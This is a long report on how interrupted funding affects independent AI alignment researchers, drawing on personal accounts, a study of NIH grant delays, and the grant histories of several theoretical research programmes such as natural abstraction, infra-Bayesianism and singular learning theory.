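Petersen teaches at Niagara University, in New York State. The Survival and Flourishing Fund listed $10,000 for the university among the grants its evaluators would have made in 2024 with another $5 million. It did not say who the money was for, but Petersen is a likely candidate.

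## What interrupted funding does to researchers

Richard Möhn, a computer science graduate in southern Japan, spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher and had funding for nine months of that time. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), he explained why he was giving up. Few people have described so exactly how a shortage of money combines with a researcher's other difficulties, though his attempt ended before the FTX Future Fund existed, and he thought he was better suited to writing software than to theory.

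Möhn called funding the main requirement because it made everything else possible. It gave him time to study and do research, and he needed results and good relationships with other researchers to get more of it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, paid him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Christiano did not find his results convincing enough to continue funding him, and Möhn had not got to know the people who could have vouched for him elsewhere. LTFF and a smaller fund run by the EA Foundation rejected him.

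He could have met more researchers by travelling, but he felt short of time and money. In early 2020 AI Safety Camp accepted him for a programme in Toronto and chose his proposal for one of its teams, which would have given him three months with the collaborators he lacked. He could not raise the money to live on from March to May, about $15,000 at the $5,000 a month he had decided was a reasonable income.

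Möhn also struggled with motivation and limited energy. He needed about eight and a half hours' sleep a night to do research, and he lost time to what he called dawdling. He got this under control at the beginning of 2020, just as his funding ended. He also doubted that his research was useful, because he couldn't check it the way he could check whether software worked. More feedback would have helped, but to get it he needed time and closer relationships, and therefore money.

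When a commenter asked what could have changed the outcome, he said he wished he had found a patient mentor in early 2016 who had time for a weekly call. He thought the mentor would have noticed that he lacked a grounding in machine learning and told him to study for a year or two. Instead, he had tried to produce results and get hired from the beginning. He also said that more funding would have broken all the circular dependencies, and that he would probably have carried on.

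Möhn blamed himself for most of this and said people had treated him well. The funders may have been right to prefer other applicants. But the short grants on offer were a poor fit for the year or two of study he later decided he had needed, because he would have had little to show when a grant came up for renewal.

### Time lost to applications

Möhn took up to a week to complete a job application, which he said badly distracted him from research. Wentworth needed only about a day for each grant application, but even Demski, despite his reputation, lost much of his research time around MIRI's closure. These are three people's recollections, and nobody seems to have recorded how many hours independent researchers typically spend on applications.

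Waiting for a funding decision can take longer than writing the application. Bergal (2023), in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, wrote that the fund had been much less reliable in the eight months since FTX collapsed, partly because the aftermath took up nearly all of at least one manager's time. Applicants couldn't know in advance whether their own decision would be slow, so a careful applicant had to allow for much longer than the usual month.

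The length of a grant affects how much a researcher can show when asking for a renewal. Suppose a theorist allows two months for the decision and wants two more to find a job if the answer is no. On a one-year grant, they have to apply after eight months. On a six-month grant, they have to apply after two, so the funder has to judge them on two months' work.

A slow decision can also put off other donors. AI Safety Support, an Australian charity, helped people enter the field with coaching, a newsletter and fiscal sponsorship. JJ Hepburn, who ran it, announced in *Shutting Down AI Safety Support* that it was pausing indefinitely. It had run out of money while waiting for LTFF to decide on its application. A few weeks earlier, Hepburn had spoken to a potential donor who could have funded the charity for a year. The donor hesitated, mainly because LTFF had still not decided, and assumed that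 LTFF had some concern.

A few days after the announcement, Hepburn learned that LTFF was short of money and would already have rejected his application if it had fallen below the fund's normal standard. If he had known this earlier, he could have told the donor, who might then have paid. Hepburn thought better communication would have helped applicants a great deal and been easier to achieve than faster decisions. An independent researcher with an application pending at one funder could lose a second funder through the same misunderstanding.

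### Isolation

Möhn lived far from the cities where most alignment researchers work, and he stayed there for his family. He tried to make up for the distance by organising a remote writing group and keeping a public calendar of events so that he would not miss any more. Neither gave him the regular contact with an experienced researcher that he wanted most.

Being around other people can help research immediately. In *Retrospective 12 [sic] Months Since MIRI*, a former MIRI researcher described talking through half-formed ideas with others, which sometimes led to a clearer explanation or a new angle. During the first half of one January, the ideas came together into a project. Mikita Balesni, who tested AI models at Apollo Research and worked from a shared office in London, then offered to spend a weekend building a first version of the experiment. That version worked and made the next steps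 obvious.

Some people lose their contacts when they lose their income. *From Passion to Depression and Pessimism* describes losing funding for work in effective altruism and feeling "deserted" by the community. A reader described a similar experience after losing a job. This reader could not afford to stay in an expensive city, and formerly friendly colleagues never got in touch again. The reader suspected that people had sought them out because of their job at a prestigious institution.

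Neither of them was describing alignment theory, and a person who feels abandoned may misjudge why others have gone quiet. But losing contacts could especially hurt independent theorists, because grantmakers rely heavily on references. Someone who drops out of touch during a funding gap may find it harder to get the next grant. One commenter on AI Safety Support's closure said the organization had helped here by giving people outside the field's inner circles someone friendly to talk to.

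People with a job or a university place can also be isolated from informed criticism, although they may have more time to look for it. Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI's secret research lacked the feedback public research gets, and he thought this had slowed it significantly. After leaving, he hoped to open more of his research calls to the public. *An AI Safety Career Switch Postmortem* describes a master's student whose faculty had nobody who knew much about AI, and whose supervisor insisted on finding an outsider to help assess the thesis.

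### Burnout and its causes

When a reader asked why AI Safety Support had closed, Hepburn replied, "Yes, burnt out. Yes, lack of funds." By then he would not have continued even with full funding, because he did not want to be in charge the next time the charity needed money. Another commenter thought the closure was entirely due to lack of funding, but added that a project is hard to restart once its unpaid staff have moved on. Both could be right, because the shortage may have exhausted Hepburn to the point where more money would not have kept him.

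The available survey covers a much wider group than alignment researchers. Spencer Greenberg, founder of the psychology website ClearerThinking.org, discussed it with podcast host Luisa Rodriguez (2026) in *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*. His team surveyed about 80 people working on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and other causes. Of these, 59% reported burnout, 68% had difficulty switching off from work, and 32% were lonely or isolated. Just over half said psychological problems had at least moderately reduced their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

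These figures come without a response rate. Even if Greenberg's team had picked the 80 people at random, the burnout figure would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. People who were struggling may also have been more willing to answer, but a survey of people still doing the work misses those who have already burned out and left. The published results do not separate AI safety from the other causes, or people on grants from people with jobs.

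Rodriguez and Greenberg concentrated on distress about the dangers themselves, including fear of extinction and guilt about resting while so much is at stake. Greenberg warned against a cycle in which people become frightened, work too hard and then have to stop. His advice included proper rest and finding motives other than guilt. That could help a frightened researcher with a secure job but would do little for one whose main worry was next month's rent.

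Distress about money and anxiety about the future can still affect each other. Some respondents said that starting concrete work had reduced their anxiety, so a researcher who loses a grant may lose both an income and something that eased that anxiety. A month after his job ended, Demski was mainly worried about money. He decided, for his own "sanity & happiness", mostly to stop thinking about funding for a while and return to research.

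In a 2026 online discussion of mental health in AI safety, one participant argued that academics' poor mental health was linked to low pay and insecure jobs, whereas AI safety was comparatively well funded. If so, similar levels of distress in the two fields would suggest that AI safety was stressful for reasons of its own. Bene replied that many people in AI safety had insecure jobs too, citing a dataset of 647 former fellows from nine AI safety and governance programmes, of whom 21.5% had done another such fellowship at some point. Many positions in AI safety last only a few months, while postdoctoral contracts usually last years.

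Bene thought that ordinary job insecurity might explain a significant part of the distress, without denying that fear of catastrophe contributed. Nobody can yet say how much of it job insecurity explains. Bene knew of no published count of how many people in AI safety have stable jobs and how many live on fellowships, grants or savings.

### Leaving the field

Money was only one of the reasons Möhn left. He could have gone back to part-time work while he filled the gaps in his knowledge, but after four years of doing what he thought he should do, he wanted to do something he enjoyed. He later considered spending three months improving his machine learning skills and then returning to alignment through an engineering job. The pandemic and his dislike of an uncertain income put him off, and he took a software job that he thought would do a lot of good, though it was outside alignment. He still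 coordinated applications for AI Safety Camp that winter. Leaving was easier for him than for the FTX grantee who had moved country.

Linda Linsefors, who had just begun interviewing people early in their AI safety careers, made what she called a wild guess in the comments that most people in Möhn's position would quit within a few years unless they got better support. Bene cited later figures for one cohort of 18 people who had completed MATS and an extension to it. Five months afterwards, six were doing independent research, four were studying for doctorates, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed. MATS attributed the unemployment partly to a shortage of positions. Five months is too soon to tell how many of the six independent researchers would last, and the cohort is so small that one or two different outcomes would change the proportions considerably.

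Some people who leave come back. One commenter on Möhn's post had given up on alignment around 2004 or 2005 and later became a software engineer, but in 2017 began doing alignment research again, unpaid, alongside a job. Hepburn stayed close to the field through his next project, Ashgro, the fiscal sponsor that AFFINE later used.

In the comments on *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*, a reader suggested to someone who had stopped trying to become a researcher that he could still train newcomers or comment on other people's proposals. The reader regretted that people so often treat training in AI safety as an all-or-nothing bet. Another reader asked whether the person had stopped for practical reasons, such as running out of funding, or for psychological ones. Möhn's account suggests that it can be hard to say which.

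People who leave seldom publish an explanation. Those who move to well-paid jobs have little to gain from writing one, and anyone hoping to apply for grants again may not want funders to read about burnout. But readers value such accounts. When Möhn republished his, he noted that it was his most popular article on LessWrong.

A commenter on the original post warned against drawing lessons from success, quoting the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's argument that comparing more and less successful companies is largely comparing luckier and less lucky ones. The criticism was aimed at a business writer Möhn had cited, but it also applies to alignment careers. If most of the people who write about their careers are those whose grants came through, their habits can look like the reason they succeeded. Möhn agreed that luck mattered but still thought some activities must work better than others.

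### Evidence from delayed laboratory grants

In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) followed laboratory staff at American universities through tax records, which include people who leave without explaining why. They studied renewed R01 grants. The R01 is the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and it usually lasts four or five years before the head of the laboratory has to renew it. In about a fifth of the renewals, funding lapsed for more than 30 days, and half of those gaps lasted 88 days or more. Renewals were delayed because Congress often passed its budget late and some applicants had to revise and resubmit their proposals.

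Tham and colleagues identified the people each grant had paid and linked them to their tax and unemployment insurance records from 2005 to 2018. They then compared how careers changed after a delayed renewal with how they changed after a prompt one. This method, difference-in-differences, works even if the two groups start from different levels, as long as they would have followed parallel paths without the delay. That assumption can't be proved, but the two groups had moved in parallel before the grants expired, and the results held up when Tham and colleagues accounted for how often each laboratory had resubmitted its application.

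About 4,200 people worked in laboratories with a single R01. Even among those whose laboratory's grant was renewed promptly, the share with no US employment rose from 4.2% just before the old grant expired to 12.3% five years later, through normal turnover. The table shows the additional effect of a delay, averaged over those five years.

| Staff of laboratories with one R01 | No US employment | No US employment and no publications | Earnings of those who stayed in US employment |
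|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +3.0 points | +2.6 points | −20% |
| Graduate students and postdocs | +6.1 points | +5.9 points | −20% |
| Faculty | +0.3 points | −0.4 points | −5% |
| Other staff | +2.6 points | +2.0 points | −34% |

The effects on faculty are too small to distinguish from zero. For everyone combined, the uncertainty range for the 3-point increase is about 0.7 to 5.3 points. Everyone counted in the second column is also counted in the first, so about 87% of the extra people without US employment, or about 26 in every 1,000 staff, were also not publishing. Tham and colleagues compared the results with the 2020 census and estimated that about half of those whom delays pushed out of US employment had left the country.

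The fall in earnings among those who stayed suggests that they did not gain by moving to private companies. They were more likely to take a new university job but no more likely to take a new industry job. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones. One laboratory head recalled a technician who had already moved to a new job by the time the money arrived.

A second grant made a large difference. Tham and colleagues found that delays had no effect on employment among about 13,500 people in laboratories with more than one R01, where the head could move salaries from the delayed grant to another. This supports the case for independent researchers to have multiple funders that do not share a donor. NIH eventually renewed every grant in the study, so a delay can end careers even when the funder approves of the work.

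The effect may be much larger or smaller for independent researchers. Laboratory staff have an employer that may lend the laboratory money or have to give them notice. One university's union contract required six months' warning if funding was not secure. Independent researchers have no such protection, but nobody can dismiss them from their own project, and a theorist with savings can keep working at home, unlike a laboratory technician.

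Independents also need renewals much more often. If one renewal in five came late, as with the R01s, a laboratory on five-year grants would have a 20% chance of a gap at each renewal. A researcher on one-year grants, who needs four renewals to work for five years, would have a 59% chance of at least one gap in that time. The study also leaves out grants that NIH refused to renew, while many independents face refusals.

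This study would be difficult to repeat for alignment theorists, even with access to tax records. Tham and colleagues counted publications in PubMed, an index of biomedical research, but many theorists publish on LessWrong. Someone who spent two years living on savings and posting there about natural abstraction would have no earnings and no indexed papers, and would look the same in the data as someone who had given up research.

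## Which lines of foundational work stalled, and which survived

Natural abstraction, a line of theory that Wentworth began on small grants, has received more money since the FTX Future Fund collapsed than it did before. Research can slow down because it loses funding, because the mathematics is too hard, or because the researchers lose faith in it. Lost funding is the more likely cause if a researcher says so or if output stops when a grant ends. It is less likely if the researcher gave an intellectual reason for changing course.

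### Natural abstraction

Wentworth's plan for alignment is to decode the concepts inside an AI system, find one that would make a good goal, and direct the system's own planning process toward it. It depends on the system's concepts matching human ones, and continuing to match when developers replace the system with a more capable one.

Some evidence already suggests that different minds arrive at similar concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear it. Engineers have also grafted parts of one neural network onto another, which would be surprising if the two represented the world in unrelated ways. But nobody had a condition that would guarantee a match, so Wentworth and Lorell set out to find one.

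Their answer is the natural latent. A latent variable is something that nobody observes directly but that helps to explain what they do observe. It is natural if it makes two parts of a system independent and an observer can recover it from either part alone. For two parts X₁ and X₂ and a latent variable Λ, the conditions are:

- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). To someone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
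- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Someone who sees only X₁, or only X₂, can work out Λ.

Suppose someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times, then flips it another 1,000 times. An observer who does not know the bias can learn about the second run from the first, since 700 heads in one make about 700 likely in the other. Once the observer knows that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the first run adds nothing more about the second, so the two runs are independent given the bias. Either run also reveals the bias fairly well, because the share of heads in 1,000 flips of this coin will usually be within three percentage points of 70%.

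The bias is only approximately a natural latent, since it can't be determined exactly from a finite run. Rounding it makes it easier to recover but leaves some of the connection between the runs unexplained. In their worked example, Wentworth and Lorell paired the bias with a cruder variable, the median flip, which records whether heads or tails were in the majority. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the two runs will have different medians only about 1.8% of the time. The median is therefore easy to recover from either run, but knowing it does not make the runs independent, because it omits the size of the majority.

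The main theorem concerns two people, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latent variables, A and B. X₁ and X₂ are independent given either variable. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice can be certain that B determines A, regardless of which B Bob chose, if and only if A is a natural latent.

The proof is short in the exact case. Given B, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so any function of X₁ is independent of any function of X₂. If A is natural, it is a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, so given B it must be independent of itself. That is possible only if B determines A. For the converse, suppose Bob uses X₁ as his latent variable. He is allowed to, because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. Alice's guarantee has to cover this choice, so X₁ alone must determine A. Bob could also have used X₂, so X₂ alone must determine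 A as well.

Wentworth and Lorell also proved an approximate version with error bounds. This mattered because the interesting natural latents are usually approximate, and Wentworth had considered approximation the biggest weakness of his earlier mathematics. But the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on their predictions and on how to divide up what they observe. Some systems have no natural latent, and even when one exists, the theorem does not guarantee that a trained network will represent it in a form people can find.

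*Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda* records a discussion in which Habryka tested the idea while assessing Wentworth's application to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). Wentworth's example was the typical genome of an oak, which a biologist can estimate from a few trees. Habryka asked what would happen if someone carved a social security number into two oaks, since any sample that left out only one tree would still contain the number. Wentworth replied that a stricter test, which left out more trees, would exclude it. But if someone carved the number into enough oaks, it would become part of the natural concept of an oak, so people can change which concepts are natural by changing the world.

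Wentworth told Habryka that almost no one had usefully built on his technical work, and that fewer than six people had found technical problems in it. Habryka thought six was quite good. LTFF's records show that more people had at least tried to build on the work. Bergal and colleagues list $26,342 for David Hahnemann and Luan Ademi to study modularity as part of Wentworth's work on selection theorems, results about the kinds of agents that selection tends to produce. Lucius Bushnaq and his collaborators received about $262,000 between May 2022 and May 2023 for research on modularity in neural networks.

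Because few readers gave him useful criticism, Wentworth wanted to test his theory by building products. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues record that LTFF gave him $200,000 in January 2024 for another year of research, partly for this purpose. He and Lorell had already started on an image editor. They hoped users could change natural latents inside an image-generating network, for example to move one person's head. They also hoped these latents would match human concepts better than the controls in similar tools did. They chose images because patterns in pixels are closer to physical objects than patterns in words are.

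They spent three or four months on the editor, trying the quickest method at every step. It did not work very well, and they learned so little from the failure that they later considered the project a major mistake. Several weeks of work on fluid mechanics also produced nothing notable. At the end of 2022, Wentworth had written that his theory was progressing faster than he expected and its practical use more slowly. He saw this as a possible sign that the theory was losing touch with reality, but the difference was too small to worry him much. A reader reminded him of this warning two years later.

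| Year | Grants in Wentworth's or Lorell's name | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $180,000 from LTFF | A test on a small network trained on handwritten digits |
| 2023 | None listed | Natural latents; start of the image editor |
| 2024 | $200,000 from LTFF | End of the image editor; extensions of the theory |
| 2025 | $258,000 for Wentworth and $230,000 for Lorell through SFF | The translation theorem in a formal paper; search for a new approach |

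The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) named Lightcone as the receiving charity for both 2025 grants. Those grants and LTFF's January 2024 grant total $688,000, compared with $295,000 in Wentworth's known grants up to September 2022.

Wentworth's one-year grant of September 2022 should have run out around September 2023, about four months before LTFF awarded the next one. He may have had savings or income that he did not publicise. The work continued, and he and Lorell published their first account of natural latents and began the image editor in late 2023.

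Wentworth gave intellectual reasons for changing direction in 2025. In his annual report, *The Plan* (2025), he called natural latents a major foothold and said he and Lorell were now mainly looking for the next one. Their theory helps identify which information about a system matters at a distance, such as the energy of a gas. It does not give the laws connecting these quantities or show how a mind would represent them. Wentworth also wanted to study natural concepts by examining how trained networks store what they have learned, but he thought this was much less well understood.

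One commenter on the report argued that concepts such as love and humour may be natural only to minds built like human ones. If so, a machine could share the human concept of a tree and still lack the concepts that alignment most needs. The commenter also thought Wentworth had tried to build a general theory from too few examples, and compared this to the mistake Francis Bacon saw in Aristotle's followers. An earlier reviewer liked some of Wentworth's intuitions but thought his technical ideas were overstated.

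Some researchers besides Wentworth and Lorell now work on the subject. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a directory of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on it, and names Eisenstat and Paul Colognese among them. LessWrong's *natural abstraction*, an index of posts, lists one in which Charlie Steiner argues that there are too many natural abstractions, as well as the first part of a series by Thane Ruthenis from September 2025.

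### Tiling agents and factored sets

MIRI was paying Demski and Garrabrant when they did most of their work on these two subjects, and both lost their salaries when it closed its agent foundations team in June 2024.

Demski considers tiling agents his main research programme. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, he describes the problem as finding out when an agent that can modify itself will preserve certain properties, such as those that make it safe. The difficulty arises when the agent wants a more intelligent successor rather than an exact copy. It cannot predict in detail what that successor will do, so it has to trust the successor on general grounds, such as an understanding of its goals. Demski hopes that the same mathematics will show when people can justifiably trust an AI.

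A 1955 theorem by the logician Martin Löb makes the problem harder. Suppose an agent will build a successor only if it can prove that everything the successor does will be safe, and the successor will take an action only if it can prove that the action is safe. If both use the same proof system, the first agent has to prove within that system that its proofs about safety are always correct. Löb showed that a consistent system containing ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The agent would therefore have to check each of the successor's possible actions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building something cleverer. It could instead give the successor a weaker proof system, but then each generation would reason less powerfully than the one before. Researchers who study tiling are looking for more satisfactory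 conditions for trust.

Demski lost much of his research time in the first half of 2024 to the closure and his search for income. He was mostly back at work by August and later found funding for 2025, 2026 and beyond, so the programme continued.

In 2021, Garrabrant introduced factored sets as a way to use statistics to work out the order of events. In the standard mathematical approach to causation, which Judea Pearl did most to develop, researchers start with a list of variables and work out which ones affect which. Garrabrant instead starts with all the possible outcomes and divides them into factors, so that one choice from each factor picks out exactly one outcome. For example, two coin flips have four possible outcomes, and the factors can be the first flip and the second flip.

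Each variable has a history, the smallest set of factors that determines it. With two coin flips as the factors, the history of the first result contains only the first flip, while the history of whether the flips match contains both. Because the first history is part of the second, Garrabrant's theory places the first result earlier in time. Variables whose histories share no factors are independent whenever the factors are independent. An observer can therefore reason from patterns in data to histories, and from histories to order in time.

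In late 2024, Garrabrant, Eisenstat and four others extended the theory in a paper on factored space models. They wanted to describe causes that operate at different levels of abstraction, such as the temperature of a gas and the movement of its molecules. In 2022, LTFF had granted $24,000 to Matthias Georg Mayer and $62,040 to Magdalena Wache, two of the other four. These small grants, as well as MIRI's salaries, may have helped fund work on the theory. The grant summaries mention theoretical research and the search for meaningful concepts in computational systems, but not factored sets.

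Lack of money explains little of the three-year gap between Garrabrant's first work on factored sets and this paper, because MIRI paid him until June 2024. In late 2022 he was writing about another subject, geometric rationality, which uses averages based on multiplication instead of addition. The paper came out about five months after his job ended, so he probably did much of the work on salary. He does not appear to have announced whether he is still working on factored sets in 2026.

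### Kosoy's theory of learning and Orthogonal's formal goal

Vanessa Kosoy wants theorems that guarantee how well an agent will learn to act. Learning theory can already show how quickly a system's errors should shrink with more data on simpler tasks. But many of these results assume that the truth is among the possibilities the system can consider. A real agent is much smaller than the world, so every complete description of the world it can hold may be wrong.

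Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, lets an agent describe only part of the world and prepare for the worst in the rest. Suppose every even-numbered digit in a long sequence is zero, while the odd-numbered digits follow a rule too complicated for the agent to represent. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to rules for the whole sequence, all of which are wrong. An infra-Bayesian agent can have a hypothesis about only the even-numbered digits, learn that it is correct, and choose actions that turn out acceptably whatever the odd-numbered digits are.

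Kosoy and Appel published the first part of the theory in 2020, and Kosoy described the state of the whole agenda in 2023. In 2024 she applied some of the ideas to bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. LTFF gave her $100,000 in late 2020. From April 2023 until around spring 2025, LTFF and MIRI split the funding of her stipend, which was about $100,000 a year.

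SFF then recommended $140,000 in its 2025 round for Kosoy's research group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, including a $50,000 speculation grant. Ashgro was to receive the money on the group's behalf. The total would support one person for about 17 months at Kosoy's earlier rate of pay. Her funding thus moved from a personal stipend to a small organisation, which still depended on grants and apparently had no large reserve.

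In 2022, Tamsin Leake proposed a more direct solution to alignment, a mathematical goal called QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval) that an AI could not misinterpret. A researcher receives a question in one file, has a fixed time to think, perhaps a week, and saves an answer in a second file. The AI searches a mathematical model of the universe for the places where exactly those two pieces of data occur, then considers what the answer would have been if the question had been different.

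The imagined researcher could use the answer to pass work on to another imagined week, so the formula could represent thousands of weeks of careful thought that nobody would have to carry out. At the end, the researcher would specify what the AI should aim for. The AI could not calculate the result exactly, but it could estimate it and act on the estimate. For this to work, the mathematics has to pick out the right files and the right alternative history, and the imagined researcher has to avoid going mad or making a serious mistake. The scheme also requires an AI that will pursue a formal goal, and companies do not build language models that way.

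LTFF gave Leake $30,000 in February 2023 for six months of independent work. Leake founded an organisation called Orthogonal that year. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists a $275,000 speculation grant to Orthogonal and $438,000 from Lightspeed Grants. Under the fund's rules for combining them, Orthogonal was due to receive the full $713,000, almost 24 times Leake's personal grant.

LTFF was very short of money in 2023, but Jaan Tallinn was giving large sums to theory through SFF and Lightspeed. Besides Orthogonal, the two funders' joint list includes $455,400 for Timaeus, $266,000 for James Payor's alignment research and $100,400 for the project Jha Agent Foundations Research. The four total about $1.53 million, more than eight times the $180,000 that LTFF gave Wentworth in September 2022. Most of the $1.53 million went to organisations, so an established theorist who could form one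 may have found it a good year for funding, unlike a beginner applying to LTFF.

SFF did not list Orthogonal among the recipients of its 2025 round. Orthogonal may not have applied, or it may have had other donors, so this alone does not show that Leake has abandoned QACI.

### Two theories of neural networks

Singular learning theory and computational mechanics both existed before alignment researchers took them up. They are also closer to the neural networks people build than tiling or QACI are, and Open Philanthropy was showing more interest in that kind of theory.

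Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, explains why a model with many parameters can behave like a simpler one. In traditional statistics, the complexity penalty for a model with *d* parameters and *n* data points is about (*d*/2) log *n*. That formula assumes that each setting of the parameters gives different predictions, but in a neural network many settings give the same predictions. Watanabe showed that the penalty is then about λ log *n*, where λ, the learning coefficient, can be much smaller than *d*/2.

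A model might predict *y* by multiplying *x* by two parameters, *a* and *b*. If *y* does not depend on *x*, the model is correct whenever *a* or *b* is zero. With two ordinary parameters, λ, which measures the model's complexity, would be 1. Here it is 1/2, so the model is about as complex as one with a single parameter. Researchers at Timaeus estimate λ at different points during a network's training. A sudden change in λ can show that the network has begun to represent the data differently, and the researchers hope that tracking it will help people notice dangerous changes as they happen.

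The subject already had an academic base in Daniel Murfet's research group at the University of Melbourne. LTFF added small grants, beginning with $8,000 in February 2023 for Liam Carroll to spend six weeks explaining the theory to computer scientists. It gave $40,000 later that year to Zachary Furman, who worked in Murfet's group, and $17,500 in March 2024 to Garrett Baker. SFF gave $20,000 for a conference and then funded Timaeus, which Jesse Hoogland and others founded in 2023.

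Some of these small grants brought their recipients into the larger programme. Carroll was one of Hoogland and Murfet's co-authors on a 2024 paper that used the learning coefficient to divide the training of small language models into stages. Baker wrote a paper with them the following year on the internal structure of such models. In 2023 Ashgro received SFF money on behalf of Timaeus, but by 2025 Timaeus had its own legal entity to receive grants. SFF recommended $276,000 for Timaeus that year, of which $206,000 depended on matching gifts from other donors.

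Another commenter on Wentworth's 2025 report thought that the theory did not yet describe how real networks learn. Watanabe's results concern an ideal Bayesian learner that compares every setting of the parameters, whereas a real network improves in small steps from its current parameters. If a solution needs 1,000 parts and none of them helps until all are in place, a network taking small steps would have to find the whole arrangement by chance. If it can learn the parts in groups, and each group helps a little, the difficulty depends mainly on the size of the largest group. The commenter still found the original theory useful as a first step. This criticism means researchers have more mathematics to do, but it does not suggest that the programme has stalled.

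Computational mechanics, which the physicist James Crutchfield helped found, is a theory of the information an observer needs to predict a process. It treats two pasts as equivalent if they lead to the same predictions about the future. For example, in a random sequence of zeros and ones where a one can never follow another one, the observer only needs to remember the last digit, so all possible pasts fall into two groups. When the state of a process is hidden, the observer has to keep track of how probable each hidden state is.

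Adam Shai, Paul Riechers and colleagues tested whether a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, tracks beliefs about the hidden process generating its data. They trained small transformers to predict the output of simple hidden processes, and used computational mechanics to calculate in advance how an ideal observer's beliefs would change. For one process, those beliefs form a fractal when plotted, and the team found the same fractal in the network's internal activity. They published this in 2024, and Shai and Riechers founded Simplex to continue the work.

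The 2023 list from SFF and Lightspeed includes $75,500 for "Shai Interpretability Research", very probably Adam Shai's project. Simplex is not on SFF's 2025 list, so it presumably had other supporters by then. As with singular learning theory, the money and the organisation came after the FTX collapse.

### Interpretability researchers who found employers

Some independent researchers in another field could stop relying on grants because an AI company wanted their skills. Between 2023 and 2024, LTFF paid several people to develop sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpreting language models. A single artificial neuron often responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder describes the activity of many neurons using a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any time. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable, such as a particular place or language.

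LTFF gave Logan Smith $40,000 for this work in October 2023, and gave Hoagy Cunningham $35,923 for a project on sparse coding. Anthropic published similar research around the same time. In LTFF's March 2024 report, Linchuan Zhang wrote that he believed Anthropic had since hired some of the independent researchers to continue their work there. He did not say which ones or how many.

Zhang thought that the independents and Anthropic had between them produced some of the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. A senior figure in the field who read an early version of his report strongly disagreed, arguing that Anthropic's research was much more valuable because it provided enough evidence to justify further work by others and the independent research did not. Zhang found this plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing, and admitted that he lacked the expertise to judge. Anthropic may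 therefore have hired people for their skills even if it did not need their earlier results.

LTFF then raised its standard for interpretability grants, because more funders and employers were supporting the subject. Some of this research had moved to a much richer organisation, so looking only at LTFF's grants could give the false impression that the research had declined.

Theorists had less chance of leaving in the same way. A company that trains language models has an obvious use for a tool that shows what is happening inside them, but less use for a theorem about natural latents until someone turns it into a tool, as Wentworth and Lorell tried to do with their image editor.

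### Whether money was the cause

Demski's account is the clearest evidence that a loss of income interrupted one of these lines, since he said that looking for grants and jobs was one of the things that took him away from research. But MIRI could have afforded to keep paying him, so his financial trouble began with its leaders' judgement about the ideas.

One commenter agreed that the work MIRI had been funding probably would not yield many useful results, but was optimistic about other alignment theory, specifically natural abstraction, singular learning theory and computational mechanics. As far as the commenter knew, MIRI's leaders had paid attention only to natural abstraction of the three.

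Money seems to have affected the speed of Wentworth's research more than its survival. At the end of 2024, he estimated that working with Lorell had made him about three times as productive, and that they needed another three- or fourfold increase to be roughly on track. If he was right, a second salary was worth far more to the research than a higher stipend for Wentworth, so SFF's recommendation of $230,000 for Lorell may have made an important difference. But by 2025 the two were looking for a missing idea, which money could not have supplied.

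The evidence for the other lines is less complete. Kosoy, Leake and the founders of Timaeus and Simplex all received substantial grants after 2022, so the FTX collapse did not stop them from raising money in the following year or two. They may still have had too little. Most of Timaeus's 2025 award, for example, depended on other donors giving too.

These lines are also unusually successful, because each had a well-known leader or organisation. LTFF paid many less established people for three or six months of theoretical work. If one of them had a promising idea in 2022 and could not get a second grant in 2023, the idea may never have become a recognised line of research. Such losses would be the most direct effect of a shortage of small grants, but almost impossible to count.

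Where there is enough evidence, the table assigns each line one of five outcomes: continued on grants, moved into an organisation, taken up by an employer, paused, or ended. No line has clearly paused or ended. The latest evidence on several lines is from 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to announce its 2026 recommendations during the autumn.

| Line | Outcome | Main evidence | Did a lack of money interrupt it? |
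|---|---|---|---|
| Natural abstraction | Continued on grants | SFF grants and a new paper in 2025 | No visible interruption |
| Tiling agents | Continued on grants | Demski's funding for 2025 and 2026 | Yes, for some months in 2024, after MIRI lost faith in the work |
| Factored sets | Not enough evidence | A paper in late 2024, but no clear sign of later work | Not before June 2024; unknown since |
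| Learning-theoretic agenda | Moved into an organisation | SFF grant to Kosoy's group in 2025 | No sign of it |
| QACI | Not enough evidence | $713,000 in 2023, but no listed SFF grant in 2025 | Unknown |
| Singular learning theory | Moved into an organisation | Timaeus had its own legal entity by 2025 | No sign of it |
| Computational mechanics | Moved into an organisation | Shai and Riechers founded Simplex | No sign of it |
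| Sparse autoencoders, for comparison | Taken up by an employer | Zhang's belief that Anthropic hired some grantees | No sign of it |

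## Independent work or an institutional home: the arguments and the present options

After 2022 some alignment theorists, including the founders of Timaeus and Simplex, built organisations around their work, while Wentworth and Demski continued to live on grants for their own research. People in the field disagree about which arrangement is better for theory. LTFF's closure in August 2026 made the disagreement more practical.

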